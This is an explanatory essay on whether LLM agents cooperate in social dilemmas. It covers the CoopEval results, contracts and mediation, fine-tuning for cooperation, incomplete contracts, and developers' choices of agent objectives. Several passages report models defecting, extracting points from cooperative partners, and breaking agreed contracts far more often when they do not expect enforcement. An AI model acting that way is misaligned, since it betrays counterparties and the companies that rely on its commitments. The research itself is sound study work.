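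The benchmark has four main games. In its prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 2 instead of 3, but a player still gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Its public goods game has three players and multiplies contributions by 1.5. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5, and the cheaper seller gets a bonus at the other's expense. In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a second player, who decides whether to share the returns.

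Without a mechanism, the five newer models nearly always defected, including the two that are not reasoning models. The difference that Li and Shirado found between reasoning and ordinary models had therefore largely disappeared. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that developers may now train ordinary models on text produced by reasoning models. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, still cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it cooperated only about a fifth of the time. Li and Shirado had found it cooperating in 95 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, so the same model can behave very differently under different instructions.

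Tewolde and colleagues then compared four types of mechanism:

- In repetition, the same players meet again after each round with a probability of 80%, and they see the last three rounds.
- In reputation, a player meets new partners and sees their recent choices. A fuller version also shows how their earlier partners had behaved towards others.
- In mediation, players can hand their decision to a program that chooses according to how many of them have delegated.
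- In contracting, players agree on payments to one another that depend on what they do.

Contracting is the only one of these that changes the payoffs for a given combination of actions. Each model drafts a contract that moves points between players without creating any. The models then vote for every draft they approve of, and the draft with the most votes wins. Ties are broken at random. Each player decides whether to accept the winning contract before the game starts. Mediation uses the same procedure to choose the program.

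The researchers scaled the scores so that 0 is what players get when everyone defects and 1 is what they get when everyone cooperates:

| Mechanism | Average score | Average score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.321 | not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.227 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
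| Contracting | 0.801 | 0.999 |

In theory, each of these mechanisms can support full cooperation as an equilibrium, though universal defection remains an equilibrium too. The theory doesn't explain why contracts did three and a half times as well as the fuller form of reputation. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that models can more easily identify what a contract changes. A contract states the new payments explicitly, whereas a player with access to reputations must interpret a partner's past and guess what it means for the next round. Models did this poorly, cooperating less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record.

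The models' written reasoning also suggests that they were responding to incentives. When they had a mechanism, the most common reasons in their explanations were their own points and the strategic equilibrium. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers used GPT-5.2 to classify the reasons, and a model's written explanation may not show what caused its choice.

In the public goods game, 94% of the drafted contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did, as did 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. In the Trust Game, most models succeeded only 50% to 67% of the time. But a group needs only one such contract if everybody can recognise it, and outside the Trust Game there was usually at least one that every player approved. These models could read and write contracts without special training, whereas the small reinforcement learners that first tested contracts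 had to practise under random ones before they could use them well.

Players benefited unequally, though the average score was 0.801. The Gemini model without reasoning scored 1.138 under contracting, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. None of the four games offers a higher total than full cooperation, so the extra points came from other players. Claude scored only 0.557, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes overly nice under contracts. A contract can solve the group's problem and still leave a company with a bad deal because its agent negotiated poorly.

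Contracts can also confuse weaker models. The researchers included a stag hunt as a simpler test, and every mechanism except contracting led GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B to cooperate in it. Hunting stag together was already an equilibrium, so the models didn't need new payoffs, and the extra steps of contracting may have made the game harder for them to understand.

### What happens when better-scoring models spread

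Companies may stop using models that earn them little. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal shares of the six models. Over 1,000 steps, each model's share grew or shrank according to how well it scored against the current mix.

Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, and the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021. With repetition, mediation or contracting, the average score rose to almost 1. Models that cooperate well earn more under these mechanisms, so selection favours them.

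The six models stayed the same and only their shares changed, so the near-perfect scores aren't evidence that any model learned to cooperate better. Part of the improvement comes from removing models that used the mechanism badly. In the public goods game with contracts, for example, Qwen3-30B had the second-best score in the original mix but fell behind as the other models' shares changed, and finished second from last. The simulation also doesn't let new models enter, including any designed to exploit the remaining ones.

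The averages before selection are uncertain too. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times and rely on results pooled across many combinations. They report margins of 0.037 for contracting, 0.082 for mediation and 0.141 for repetition, so the order of these three could change with more data.

The results also depend on how the researchers set up each mechanism. Tewolde notes that contracts and mediation may have succeeded partly because of the voting procedure, and that reputation might work better if the players could agree on how to judge one another. In a follow-up experiment, he and his colleagues told models how similar they were to their partners. Cooperation generally rose with the reported similarity, and it mattered little whether the scores came from a meaningful comparison or were arbitrary. Models can therefore react to information that is irrelevant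 to their payoffs.

The newest of the six models date from late 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. CoopEval also didn't test models with extra training for negotiation. A stronger model may understand contracts better, but it may also write contracts that favour itself more and spot weaknesses in other models' contracts. CoopEval shows that models told to maximise their own points often cooperate when a contract makes cooperation the higher-scoring choice, but not that this will last against opponents trained to exploit them.

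### Training the model to cooperate

Instead of using contracts, which leave a model's objective unchanged, a developer can train the model to prefer cooperation. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) fine-tuned (further trained) Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model, on a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the depot example. They used reinforcement learning with rewards based on moral principles.

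One reward is utilitarian and equals the sum of both players' payoffs, which makes cooperating dominant. Another, based on duty, subtracts points if the model defects against a partner that cooperated in the previous round, but not if the partner defected.

Tennant and colleagues report that some of the strategies learned in this way carried over to other simple games. *MoralReason* (2025) questions how much this proves, because the new games were similar to the one used in training. A model may have learned either a general concern for the other player or which option to choose when given a small table of payoffs. The training also rewarded only the model's choices, so it is hard to tell what reasoning led to them.

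*Pedagogical Games*, a later study, tested whether training transfers to less similar situations. Its training games contained only numbers and no moral language, yet the fine-tuned model took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only after training on repeated public goods games, not two-player games of reciprocity, and only when the environment's difficulty suited the model's ability. The repeated prisoner's dilemma seems to be a reciprocity game of this kind, so it may be a poor choice for teaching cooperation generally, even though it is the simplest game for teaching it.

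Fine-tuning can also make a model more selfish. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025) calculated the best choices for two imaginary players, one purely self-interested and one who also had a moral motive, in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of choices. This training uses correct answers instead of rewards, and a fairly small set of them can be enough to change a model's behaviour in the game. A developer that can train an agent to cooperate can therefore use the same method to reverse the change.

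Presenting a situation in moral terms is less reliable. Backmann, Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, placed language models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with an explicit moral context. The models often failed to act morally, particularly when doing so reduced their own payoff, which is when a social dilemma requires a cooperative disposition.

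Even a lasting disposition to cooperate can leave the company that uses the model worse off. GPT-4o's average score in CoopEval without a mechanism was −0.132, less than it would have earned if everyone had defected. Against the population that remained after selection, it scored −0.335. A model trained to maximise the sum of payoffs could be exploited in the same way. A model whose only rule is not to betray cooperators could protect itself after seeing its partner defect, but if two such models both started by defecting, nothing in that rule would make them stop.

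## What can payments and contracts not reach?

The models in CoopEval could read all the payoffs, and the software recorded every choice, so a contract could attach a payment to any combination of actions. By contrast, the depot's owner may not know what an extra hour is worth to each company, and the companies may be unable to prove in court what happened in a given week.

### Payoffs that only the players know

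The owner could ask the companies for the figures it needs to set a bonus or a Pigouvian tax, but they will overstate what they give up if they expect a bonus, and their losses if they expect compensation.

Bargaining between the companies doesn't solve this, because each knows only what a deal is worth to itself. Suppose one company has booked an hour of charging and the other wants to buy it. Each values the hour at between $0 and $600, with all amounts equally likely, and neither knows the other's figure. By Coase's reasoning, the hour should end up with the company that values it more. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no voluntary bargaining procedure can guarantee that outcome.

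Their theorem concerns a seller with one object and a possible buyer. Each trader knows its own valuation and treats the other's as a random draw, independent of its own, with positive probability density throughout some interval. Both care only about their average gain, counted in money. If the two intervals overlap by more than a single point, no trading procedure can have all of these properties without an outside subsidy:

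- It is *incentive-compatible*, meaning that each trader does best on average by reporting its valuation honestly if the other does too.
- It is *individually rational*, meaning that each trader, knowing its own valuation, expects to lose nothing by taking part.
- It is *ex post efficient*, meaning that the buyer gets the object whenever it values it more than the seller does, and the seller keeps it whenever the reverse is true.

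The theorem covers haggling as well as formal reports, because a mediator could ask the traders for their valuations and carry out whatever strategies they would have used, with the same outcome.

If a buyer's report can raise the price it pays, the buyer will understate its valuation. One way to prevent this is to charge the buyer the seller's valuation, which the buyer cannot influence, and to pay the seller the buyer's valuation. If the hour is worth $200 to the seller and $500 to the buyer, the buyer pays $200, the seller receives $500, and somebody else has to supply the missing $300. The subsidy averages $100 an hour over all possible valuations, including those where no trade takes place. Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula shows that no smaller average subsidy is enough.

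Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades must fail. In a procedure that the economists Chatterjee and Samuelson studied, both companies name a price at the same time and trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, the holder asks for two thirds of its valuation plus $150, and the buyer offers two thirds of its valuation plus $50. If the hour is worth $240 to the holder and $360 to the buyer, the holder asks for $310, the buyer offers $290, and they miss a gain of $120. They trade only when the buyer's valuation is at least $150 higher than the holder's. That happens in 28% of cases, although trade would be worthwhile in half. They still get 84% of the possible gains, because the trades they miss are the least valuable. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other voluntary procedure without a subsidy does better on average in this example.

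The theorem applies only to a continuous range of valuations. If the hour were worth either $100 or $400 to the holder and either $0 or $300 to the buyer, a fixed price of $200 would produce every worthwhile trade. But if there is even a small chance of the valuations in between, the theorem applies again.

The theorem also requires that traders be free to refuse once they know their own valuations. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already shown that trade can be efficient without a subsidy if some traders take part even when they expect to lose. So the companies could avoid the problem by signing a binding agreement before either knows how busy its weeks will be, since each would then judge the agreement by its average result. And the theorem assumes that each trader cares only about its own gain. Two agents that maximised the companies' combined earnings would have no reason to misstate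 what an hour was worth.

### Inferring payoffs from responses to payments

An outsider may be able to learn the agents' payoffs without asking. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, a payer knows which actions the agents can take, but knows only that their payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The agents play the same game for T rounds. The payer observes their choices and can send each agent a private signal and pay it up to 2 per round. The agents are no-regret learners, and each one's total regret, counted separately for each signal, is at most C√T for some constant C.

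The payer lowers the payment for whatever action the agent chooses and raises the payments for the others, keeping the average across actions at 1. Over many rounds, the average payments come to offset the differences between the agent's own payoffs. If we divide the depot's earnings by 4 to fit the scale, the payments average 1.125 for cooperating and 0.875 for hoarding. The difference of 0.25 corresponds to the $1,000 that a company gains by hoarding. Simply raising the bonus for cooperating until the agent switches is unreliable, because a learner's choices depend on everything it has earned so far, so it may keep hoarding long after the payments change.

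With several agents, the payer studies one at a time. It signals an action to each of the others and pays 2 to any that follow the signal, then repeats this for every combination of their actions. The signals also keep an agent's earlier experience from affecting its behaviour while the payer studies it.

To learn all the payoffs to within ε, the payer needs a number of rounds that is polynomial in C and M, divided by ε², where M is the number of possible combinations of actions. No method can always succeed in fewer than C²/(4ε²) rounds, or in fewer than roughly nM log(1/ε) rounds for n agents. This is hard for large groups because M grows quickly with the number of agents. With two actions each, two companies have 4 combinations, ten have 1,024, and thirty have more than a billion. Even with two companies, if C is 1 and the agents play once a week, learning the depot's payoffs to within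 $200 can take at least 100 weeks.

Learning the agents' payoffs is also expensive. While the payer studies one company's agent, it pays that company about 1 per round and the other company 2. In the depot example, these payments total $12,000 a week, twice the companies' combined earnings when they cooperate. The cost matters less if play continues long enough afterwards. Once the payer knows the payoffs, it can steer the agents. Its shortfall from the best possible long-run result, after subtracting payments, then shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds.

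However, the owner can learn from payments only how an agent compares its own actions. Suppose that each company earned 1 by hoarding and 0 by holding back, whatever the other did. Agents would respond to any payments just as they do at the depot, because hoarding earns a company 1 more than holding back in both games. But mutual hoarding is the worst outcome at the depot and the best in this other game. So the owner can learn how large a bonus it must pay for cooperation, but not whether cooperation is worth having. It also cannot learn the right Pigouvian tax, which depends on how much hoarding harms the other company.

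The method works because no-regret learners respond to the payments they get, even when this reveals information that will lower their later payments. A company that knew the owner was using its choices to set a permanent bonus could instruct its agent to hold out for more. The method also requires payoffs to stay the same throughout, but they change if some weeks are busier than others.

### Events that a court cannot verify

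A contract can fail even when both companies know everything that matters. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, point out that the parties often cannot describe every relevant situation precisely enough for a court to verify later which one occurred. Economists call the resulting contract *incomplete*. The parties can partly make up for this with a procedure for revising the terms.

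Sometimes the missing detail does no harm. If a company must pay 3 to the other company whenever it hoards, it will hoard only in emergencies, when it gains more from the extra hours than the other loses, just as it would under the Pigouvian tax. A court therefore doesn't have to establish whether there was an emergency.

A single price can fail when the harm varies. Suppose that only the first company can hoard. In a crowded week, the extra hours bring it 2 and cost the other company 3. In a slack week, they bring it 1 and cost the other nothing. The first company should book them only in slack weeks. But the payment must be at least 2 to deter it in crowded weeks and at most 1 to let it book in slack weeks. If a court cannot tell the weeks apart, any payment will lead to the wrong choice in at least one kind of week, and each wrong choice costs the companies 1 in total. If half the weeks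 are crowded, they lose at least 0.5 a week on average.

An agent that puts a prosocial weight of 2 on total earnings needs no payment. In a crowded week, hoarding would earn its company 2 but reduce the total by 1, which the agent counts as a loss of 2, so it has no reason to hoard. In a slack week, booking raises both its company's earnings and the total, so the agent books.

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, build a general theory on cases of this type. They group possible states of the world into cells. A mechanism's rules can depend on which cell has occurred, but not on which state within the cell. A cell is *incontractible* if no combination of actions is best in all of its states. The crowded and slack weeks form such a cell. For a mechanism M, they define the *cooperation gap* as

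Δ(M) = E[W*(ω) − W̄(M, ω)],

where W*(ω) is the highest possible welfare in state ω, W̄(M, ω) is the welfare in the best Nash equilibrium for self-interested agents under M, and E is the average over states. Their main theorem gives conditions under which this gap is positive for every available mechanism. It is at least the probability of the least likely state times the smallest loss from any suboptimal outcome. In the example of crowded and slack weeks, that minimum is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is also the smallest loss that a fixed payment can achieve.

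But the theorem's key condition, *strict incontractibility*, already assumes most of the conclusion. It requires that, under every available mechanism, there are states with positive probability in which no welfare-maximising outcome is an equilibrium. Even the best equilibrium falls short of the best outcome in those states and can't exceed it in the others, so average welfare must fall below the maximum. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show how often the condition holds. An incontractible cell doesn't guarantee the condition, since the ordinary and emergency weeks form such a cell and a payment of 3 still works in both.

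Huang and colleagues show that the condition holds in two realistic situations. In one, the evidence looks the same whether an agent cooperates or defects, so payments cannot depend on which it did. In the other, the gain from defecting is larger than any reward or penalty the mechanism can apply. They grant that the condition fails if contracts can cover everything relevant, or if unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome, but they consider these settings unrealistic.

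Economists disagree about how much unverifiable events limit contracts. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that parties who can foresee their possible payoffs may not need to describe the events that produce them. At the depot, a contract could require both companies to report whether the week was crowded and make both pay the owner a large fine if their reports differ. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium. After a disagreement, however, both companies would prefer to cancel the fines, and if they can, the threat of fines would do little to keep them honest. In *Foundations of incomplete contracts* (1998), Hart and Moore answered an earlier version of the criticism with a model that gives rigorous reasons for contracts to be incomplete. In *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (2002), Maskin continued to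 dispute the foundations of incomplete-contract theory but called its conceptual results valuable.

Huang and colleagues show that prosocial agents can close the gap, assuming the agents have enough information to identify the best outcome in each state. If the prosocial weight is large enough, that outcome is an equilibrium, although, as with the selfishness level, there may also be worse equilibria. Prosocial agents do better than the contract because they act on information that the contract cannot use. The first company's agent must know whether the other company's vans need the hours. If neither agent knows this, they won't know what to do, even if they care about the total.

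### Contracts that leave effort uncovered

Huang and colleagues tested the theory on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. In 27,000 one-shot games, two copies of a model played a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt presented as a business or policy decision. In half the games, each player also chose high or low effort, and contracts could not depend on that choice.

Applying their formula to the depot's payoffs shows the problem. When both companies cooperate, they earn:

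| | Player 2 makes high effort | Player 2 makes low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 makes high effort** | 2.67, 2.67 | 2.17, 3 |
| **Player 1 makes low effort** | 3, 2.17 | 2, 2 |

A contract can stop the companies from hoarding, but each still gains by slacking while the other works. This is more a problem of hidden actions than of indistinguishable events. The survey *Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory* treats the two as separate reasons why contracts fall short.

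The players had no contract, a contract that nothing enforced, or one that a program enforced by changing actions, imposing fines or transferring points. Where there was a contract, they negotiated it themselves. The researchers told some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's total, and gave the rest no instruction about whose payoff mattered. With hidden effort, the average efficiency across the five models was:

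| Game and contract | Told to be selfish | No such instruction | Told to be prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, no contract | 0.0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, unenforced contract | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100.0% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, enforced contract | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |
| Stag hunt, no contract | 15.1% | 28.1% | 100.0% |
| Stag hunt, unenforced contract | 16.7% | 94.4% | 99.5% |
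| Stag hunt, enforced contract | 32.1% | 82.4% | 97.7% |

Efficiency here appears to mean the share of runs that reached exactly the best outcome, so it overstates the loss. If one company at the depot works and the other slacks, they earn 5.17 together, only 3% less than the maximum of 5.33, but the run counts as a failure. These lopsided outcomes are also the equilibria once a contract rules out hoarding. Selfish agents with enforced contracts earned 63% as much as prosocial agents without contracts in the prisoner's dilemma, and 87% as much in the stag hunt.

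When effort was left out of the games, the difference between selfish and prosocial agents under enforced contracts fell to 16 percentage points in both, too little to rule out chance. Hidden effort therefore explains most of the loss under enforced contracts. A different contract might have prevented that loss. If each company at the depot gave the other slightly more than 40% of its earnings, working hard would be the best response to a partner who works hard, and a court would have to verify only earnings, not effort. The agents in the experiment could not write such a contract because the programs could transfer only fixed numbers of points and used a payoff table that left out effort.

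The agents that were not told whose payoff to maximise are the most useful comparison, because a company might well deploy a model that way. In the prisoner's dilemma, an enforced contract raised their efficiency from 9.2% to 87.3%, and the prosocial instruction added another 12.6 points. An unenforced contract did about as well as an enforced one. These agents usually made a high effort, although no contract could require it. The wording of the prompts may have helped, since an example prompt that Huang and colleagues publish tells the model to honour its commitment.

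They also estimated each model's prosocial weight from how it played the games without hidden effort, contracts or instructions about whose payoff to maximise. They assumed that a model usually, but not always, chooses the action with the higher value, and estimated its weight and consistency together. GPT-4o's estimated weight was 4.1, which they treat as a cautious lower estimate because the data cannot clearly separate strong concern for others from inconsistent play. The estimate was 0.11 for GPT-5.4 and zero for the other three models. This fits CoopEval, where GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated without a mechanism.

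A fixed weight on the total doesn't explain the results with contracts, though. Mutual high effort is an equilibrium only if the weight is at least 2, because an agent that slacks gains twice as much as the total loses. Models with weights near zero should therefore have slacked, but they usually worked hard once they had agreed on a contract. Their concern for the total seems to depend on the situation.

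### Fishing from a shared lake

The same researchers ran 900 simulations in which five agents fished from a lake for up to 12 months. The number of agents told to maximise the group's catch ranged from none to all five. The lake held at most 100 tons of fish. In half the runs, the fish left after each month's catch doubled, up to that limit. In the rest, regrowth varied unpredictably. With steady doubling, five agents who each take 10 tons a month can catch 600 tons in a year without depleting the lake.

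Averaged over all contract settings, groups of five prosocial agents caught about 120 tons more than groups of five selfish agents, and their lakes lasted about four months longer. Unenforced contracts added only about 30 tons. Enforced contracts reduced the catch by 28 tons when regrowth was steady and made no clear difference when regrowth varied.

With steady regrowth, the agents could have written the ideal contract in one sentence. They did badly because they set limits far below what the lake could sustain and rarely raised them. They renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which their enforced contract was provably inefficient. This is poor drafting, which a more capable model might avoid, and it is weak evidence on whether contracts are unavoidably incomplete. Prosocial instructions did not always prevent it. In one set of five runs with prosocial GPT-4o agents, enforced contracts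 and variable regrowth, the lake always survived, but three groups harvested only about a ton per agent.

A contract's effect can depend partly on whether the agent expects it to be enforced. In a smaller test, Huang and colleagues gave Grok 4.1 Fast the same contract but varied whether they told it to expect enforcement. In the one-shot games, it broke the contract 4% of the time when told to expect enforcement and 27% when not. In the fishing game, the figures were 51% and 85%. These results come from only one model.

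### What the prosocial instruction tested

The researchers told the prosocial fishing agents to maximise the group's total catch, explaining that if they caught 10 and the others caught 40, their reward would be 50. The researchers then judged the groups largely by that total. The results show that models can maximise a total when told to, but not that a developer can give them a lasting concern for others, or that such a concern would survive a user's instruction to put the user first. The comparison with selfish agents also exaggerates the benefit, because the researchers had explicitly told those agents to care only about their own catch.

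Huang and colleagues tested no weights between these extremes, so their experiments don't show how much concern for others would have been enough. They also chose games in which the best total gives every player an equal share. In other games, players' shares of the best total can be very unequal, as with the full-time river cleaner in Clean Up.

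## Do developers gain by giving their agents cooperative objectives?

An agent that holds back at the depot lowers its company's payoff by 1, whatever the other agent does. A cooperative objective therefore benefits the company only if it leads the other agent to hold back too. That depends mainly on whether the other agent can find out the first agent's objective.

Suppose each delivery company first chooses its agent's objective, and the agents then book the hours. This is the *design game*. Its players are the companies, its moves are objectives, and its payoffs are what the companies earn from their agents' play. Each company can choose one of three objectives:

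- A *selfish* agent maximises its own company's earnings, so it always hoards.
- A *prosocial* agent puts a weight above 1/2 on the two companies' total earnings, so it always cooperates.
- A *matching* agent maximises its own company's earnings plus a bonus of 1.5 if both agents cooperate. It cooperates if it expects the other agent to cooperate, and hoards if it expects the other to hoard.

The same bonus turned the depot into a stag hunt when the owner offered it in cash. Here it is only a number in the objective, so nobody pays it and the companies' earnings stay the same.

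### When agents can see each other's objectives

If each agent knows the other's objective before it books, the companies earn:

| | Company 2 selfish | Company 2 prosocial | Company 2 matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 selfish** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Company 1 prosocial** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Company 1 matching** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 or 1, 1 |

If the companies can choose only between selfish and prosocial agents, they face the original prisoner's dilemma, so both choose selfish agents and each earns 1.

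A matching agent changes this by hoarding against a selfish one, so a company that chooses a selfish agent against it earns 1 instead of 4. If two matching agents cooperate with each other, each company earns 3, and neither can gain by changing its objective alone, because switching to a selfish agent would earn it 1 and switching to a prosocial agent would still earn it 3. Both companies choosing matching agents is therefore an equilibrium of the design game.

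It is also an equilibrium for both companies to choose selfish agents, because a company can't earn more than 1 against an agent that always hoards. But a company risks nothing by switching to a matching agent first, since that agent will detect that the other is selfish, hoard too, and earn the same 1. In a stag hunt, by contrast, a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing. If a company deals with many others, some using selfish agents and some using matching ones, a matching agent never earns less than a selfish agent would, and it earns 2 more whenever it meets another matching agent.

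Prosocial agents can undermine this cooperation. A prosocial agent earns 3 against a matching agent, the same as another matching agent would, so companies have no reason to avoid the simpler prosocial objective. But a selfish agent earns 4 against a prosocial agent and 1 against a matching one. Once more than two thirds of the other agents are prosocial, a selfish agent averages more than 3, and companies have a reason to switch back to selfish objectives.

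Two matching agents may also both hoard, because each hoards if it expects the other to. A company can make cooperation more likely by raising the bonus in its agent's objective. With a bonus of 10, the agent cooperates if it thinks the other has more than a one in ten chance of cooperating. A developer can set the bonus just by changing a number, but the depot's owner would have to pay 20 a week for bonuses of that size.

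### Delegates with known instructions

Economists studied this kind of choice before AI agents existed. Thomas Schelling observed in the 1950s that a player can gain by committing in advance, for example by handing the decision to a delegate with instructions that nobody can change afterwards.

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, analyse a game in which players hire agents to play for them and everyone knows the agents' contracts. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai show that, for a special class of games, every Pareto-optimal outcome can become the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium of the delegation game. Players can therefore use delegates to reach an efficient outcome that they could not reach without them.

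Mutual cooperation at the depot is Pareto-optimal, and visible objectives can make it an equilibrium of the design game, but they can't make it the only one. If both companies have selfish agents, neither can gain by being the only one to change objectives, however many others are available.

The theorem also does not determine which efficient outcome the players will reach. Fershtman and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two firms that compete on quantity. Many ways of dividing a cartel's profit are efficient for the firms, and each firm would like a larger share.

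### When objectives are hidden

Now suppose the companies set their agents' objectives in secret and the agents meet only once. Both companies have announced matching agents, and both agents believe the announcements and cooperate. A company that switches to a selfish agent then earns 4 instead of 3, because the other agent can't notice the switch before booking.

Cooperation therefore can't last in any equilibrium. Neither agent sees the other's objective, so neither can base its choice on it. Whatever the other agent chooses, a company earns 1 more if its own agent hoards, so each company wants an agent that hoards. Each agent can work this out about the other company, so even a matching agent will expect the other agent to hoard and will hoard too.

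In a large population, the same thing can happen gradually. Suppose companies meet at random, a share *s* of them have selfish agents, and the rest have matching agents. Everyone knows *s*, but nobody can see a particular agent's objective. With a bonus of 1.5, matching agents can keep cooperating if *s* is at most one third. While they do, a company with a matching agent earns 3(1 − *s*) on average, and one with a selfish agent earns 4(1 − *s*) + *s*, which is always 1 more. If companies copy the higher earners, the selfish share will pass one third. The matching agents then stop cooperating, and every company earns 1.

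A bonus of 10 would delay this until nine tenths of the companies had selfish agents. But at that point a company with a matching agent would earn only 0.3, less than if everybody hoarded. The high bonus helps matching agents cooperate with each other when objectives are visible, but it also makes them easier to exploit when objectives are hidden.

Partial visibility can be enough to deter a developer from switching its agent to a selfish objective. If the other agent notices the selfish objective with probability *r* before it books, a secret switch earns 1 with probability *r* and 4 otherwise, or 4 − 3*r* on average. This is less than the 3 earned by not switching whenever *r* is above one third. The calculation leaves open how an agent could verify an objective and what would stop the developer from revising it later.

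Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asks whether contracts can still work as commitments when other players can't observe them. He argues that such contracts cannot change the Nash equilibrium outcomes if it is common knowledge that the employer and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that some contract solves the ordinary problems between them, such as how to motivate the agent.

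Katz adds that these conditions typically do not hold. An employer may then write terms only to motivate the agent or share risk, and those terms may also commit the agent in its dealings with others. For example, a delivery company might pay its booking clerk a flat salary because the clerk can't afford a bad month, which leaves the clerk with no financial reason to hoard hours. Another company that has never seen the contract may still guess that the salary is flat, because it knows why an employer would offer one.

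An AI agent might have a similar commitment if its developer trained it to be considerate for some other reason, such as pleasing customers, and removing the trait would be expensive. Other companies could then rely on the trait without inspecting the agent's objective. But the developer will keep the trait only if removing it would cost more than the extra earnings from hoarding. If a company can remove it by adding a line to the agent's instructions, others have little reason to rely on it.

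### Which objectives survive

Developers may keep the objectives that have earned well and drop the rest, without analysing the design game. Economists model this process as the evolution of preferences, in which players act on their preferences, but the preferences spread according to the material payoffs they bring.

Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, summarise the earlier results for players who meet at random. Evolution usually favours something other than pure self-interest if players know each other's preferences, but it leads to self-interest if preferences are private.

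Alger and Weibull credit Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) with a more precise result for hidden preferences in games with finitely many actions. A stable population must play a symmetric Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs, and every *strict* symmetric equilibrium, in which a player would lose by switching alone, is stable. Mutual hoarding is the only equilibrium at the depot, and it is strict, so it is the only stable outcome.

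This result establishes how a stable population behaves but not which objectives its members have. Agents that match what others do will hoard if they all expect hoarding, and their companies will then earn as much as companies with selfish agents. But unconditional cooperators become a smaller share of the population, as GPT-4o did in CoopEval's simulation without a mechanism.

Alger and Weibull then drop the assumption that players meet at random. People often deal with relatives, neighbours or others who share their values, so players with the same preferences may meet more often than they would by chance. Alger and Weibull measure this tendency with an *index of assortativity*, σ, which is the probability that a member of a new type of player meets another member when the type is still very rare. It is 0 if players meet at random and 1 if they meet only their own type.

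The preferences that survive combine two aims. Let π(x, y) be the material payoff to a player that uses strategy x against strategy y. The player maximises

(1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x).

The first term is the player's actual payoff. The second is the payoff it would get if the other player acted the same way, which Alger and Weibull relate to Kant's categorical imperative. The weight κ is the player's *degree of morality*. Their main finding is that evolution selects the degree of morality equal to σ.

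A population with κ = σ can resist any rare type that would behave differently, provided that its members always have a single best reply to each strategy such a population can settle on. If a population instead settles on a single strategy that players with κ = σ would not settle on, some rare type will earn more than that population, provided that every kind of preference can arise.

At the depot, an agent that cooperates costs its company 1 and gives the other company 3. A moral agent weighs that full cost against 3κ, which is κ times what it would receive if the other agent also cooperated. It therefore cooperates when κ is above one third. When cooperators are rare among hoarders, they meet each other with probability σ and earn their companies 3σ on average, while hoarders earn theirs about 1. Cooperators therefore spread if σ is above the same threshold of one third, even when nobody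 can see anyone's objective.

A high degree of this kind of morality can remove a bad equilibrium that a prosocial weight leaves in place. In the stag hunt where a hare is always worth 3, no weight on total payoffs makes a hunter go for the stag while the partner takes a hare. A moral hunter values going for the stag at 4κ even then, because it considers what would happen if both did so, and it will go for the stag if κ is above three quarters.

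AI agents may often meet agents like themselves, because many companies rent the same model. Suppose one vendor supplies agents to a share *m* of all companies, and its agents meet others at random and can't tell which ones run the same model. If the vendor makes all its agents cooperate, each customer loses 1 per encounter but receives 3 whenever its partner is another customer. The customers gain on average if 3*m* exceeds 1, so the vendor needs more than a third of the market. In Conitzer's example of two self-driving cars of the same make, *m* is 1.

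However, each customer would still earn 1 more by instructing its own agent to hoard, because that instruction wouldn't change how the customer's partners behave. A vendor with a large market share may therefore have a reason to choose a cooperative objective, but the companies that rent its model don't have the same reason to keep it.

### Users who misreport their interests

Agents that interact repeatedly can respond to another agent's objective without seeing it, because the objective affects how that agent behaves. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) examines users who tell their no-regret learning agents what each outcome is worth, then let the agents play the same game many times. The users care about their true average earnings but can give their agents false values.

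A user can sometimes gain by giving its own agent false figures. The agent does its best with the figures it has, so false ones can lead it to make mistakes, but the other agent also adapts to the changed behaviour. The user gains overall if it benefits more from the other agent's response than it loses from its own agent's mistakes.

In Kolumbus and Nisan's first example, the first user has these true payoffs:

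| | Agent 2 plays left | Agent 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays top** | 1 | 3 |
| **Agent 1 plays bottom** | 2 | 4 |

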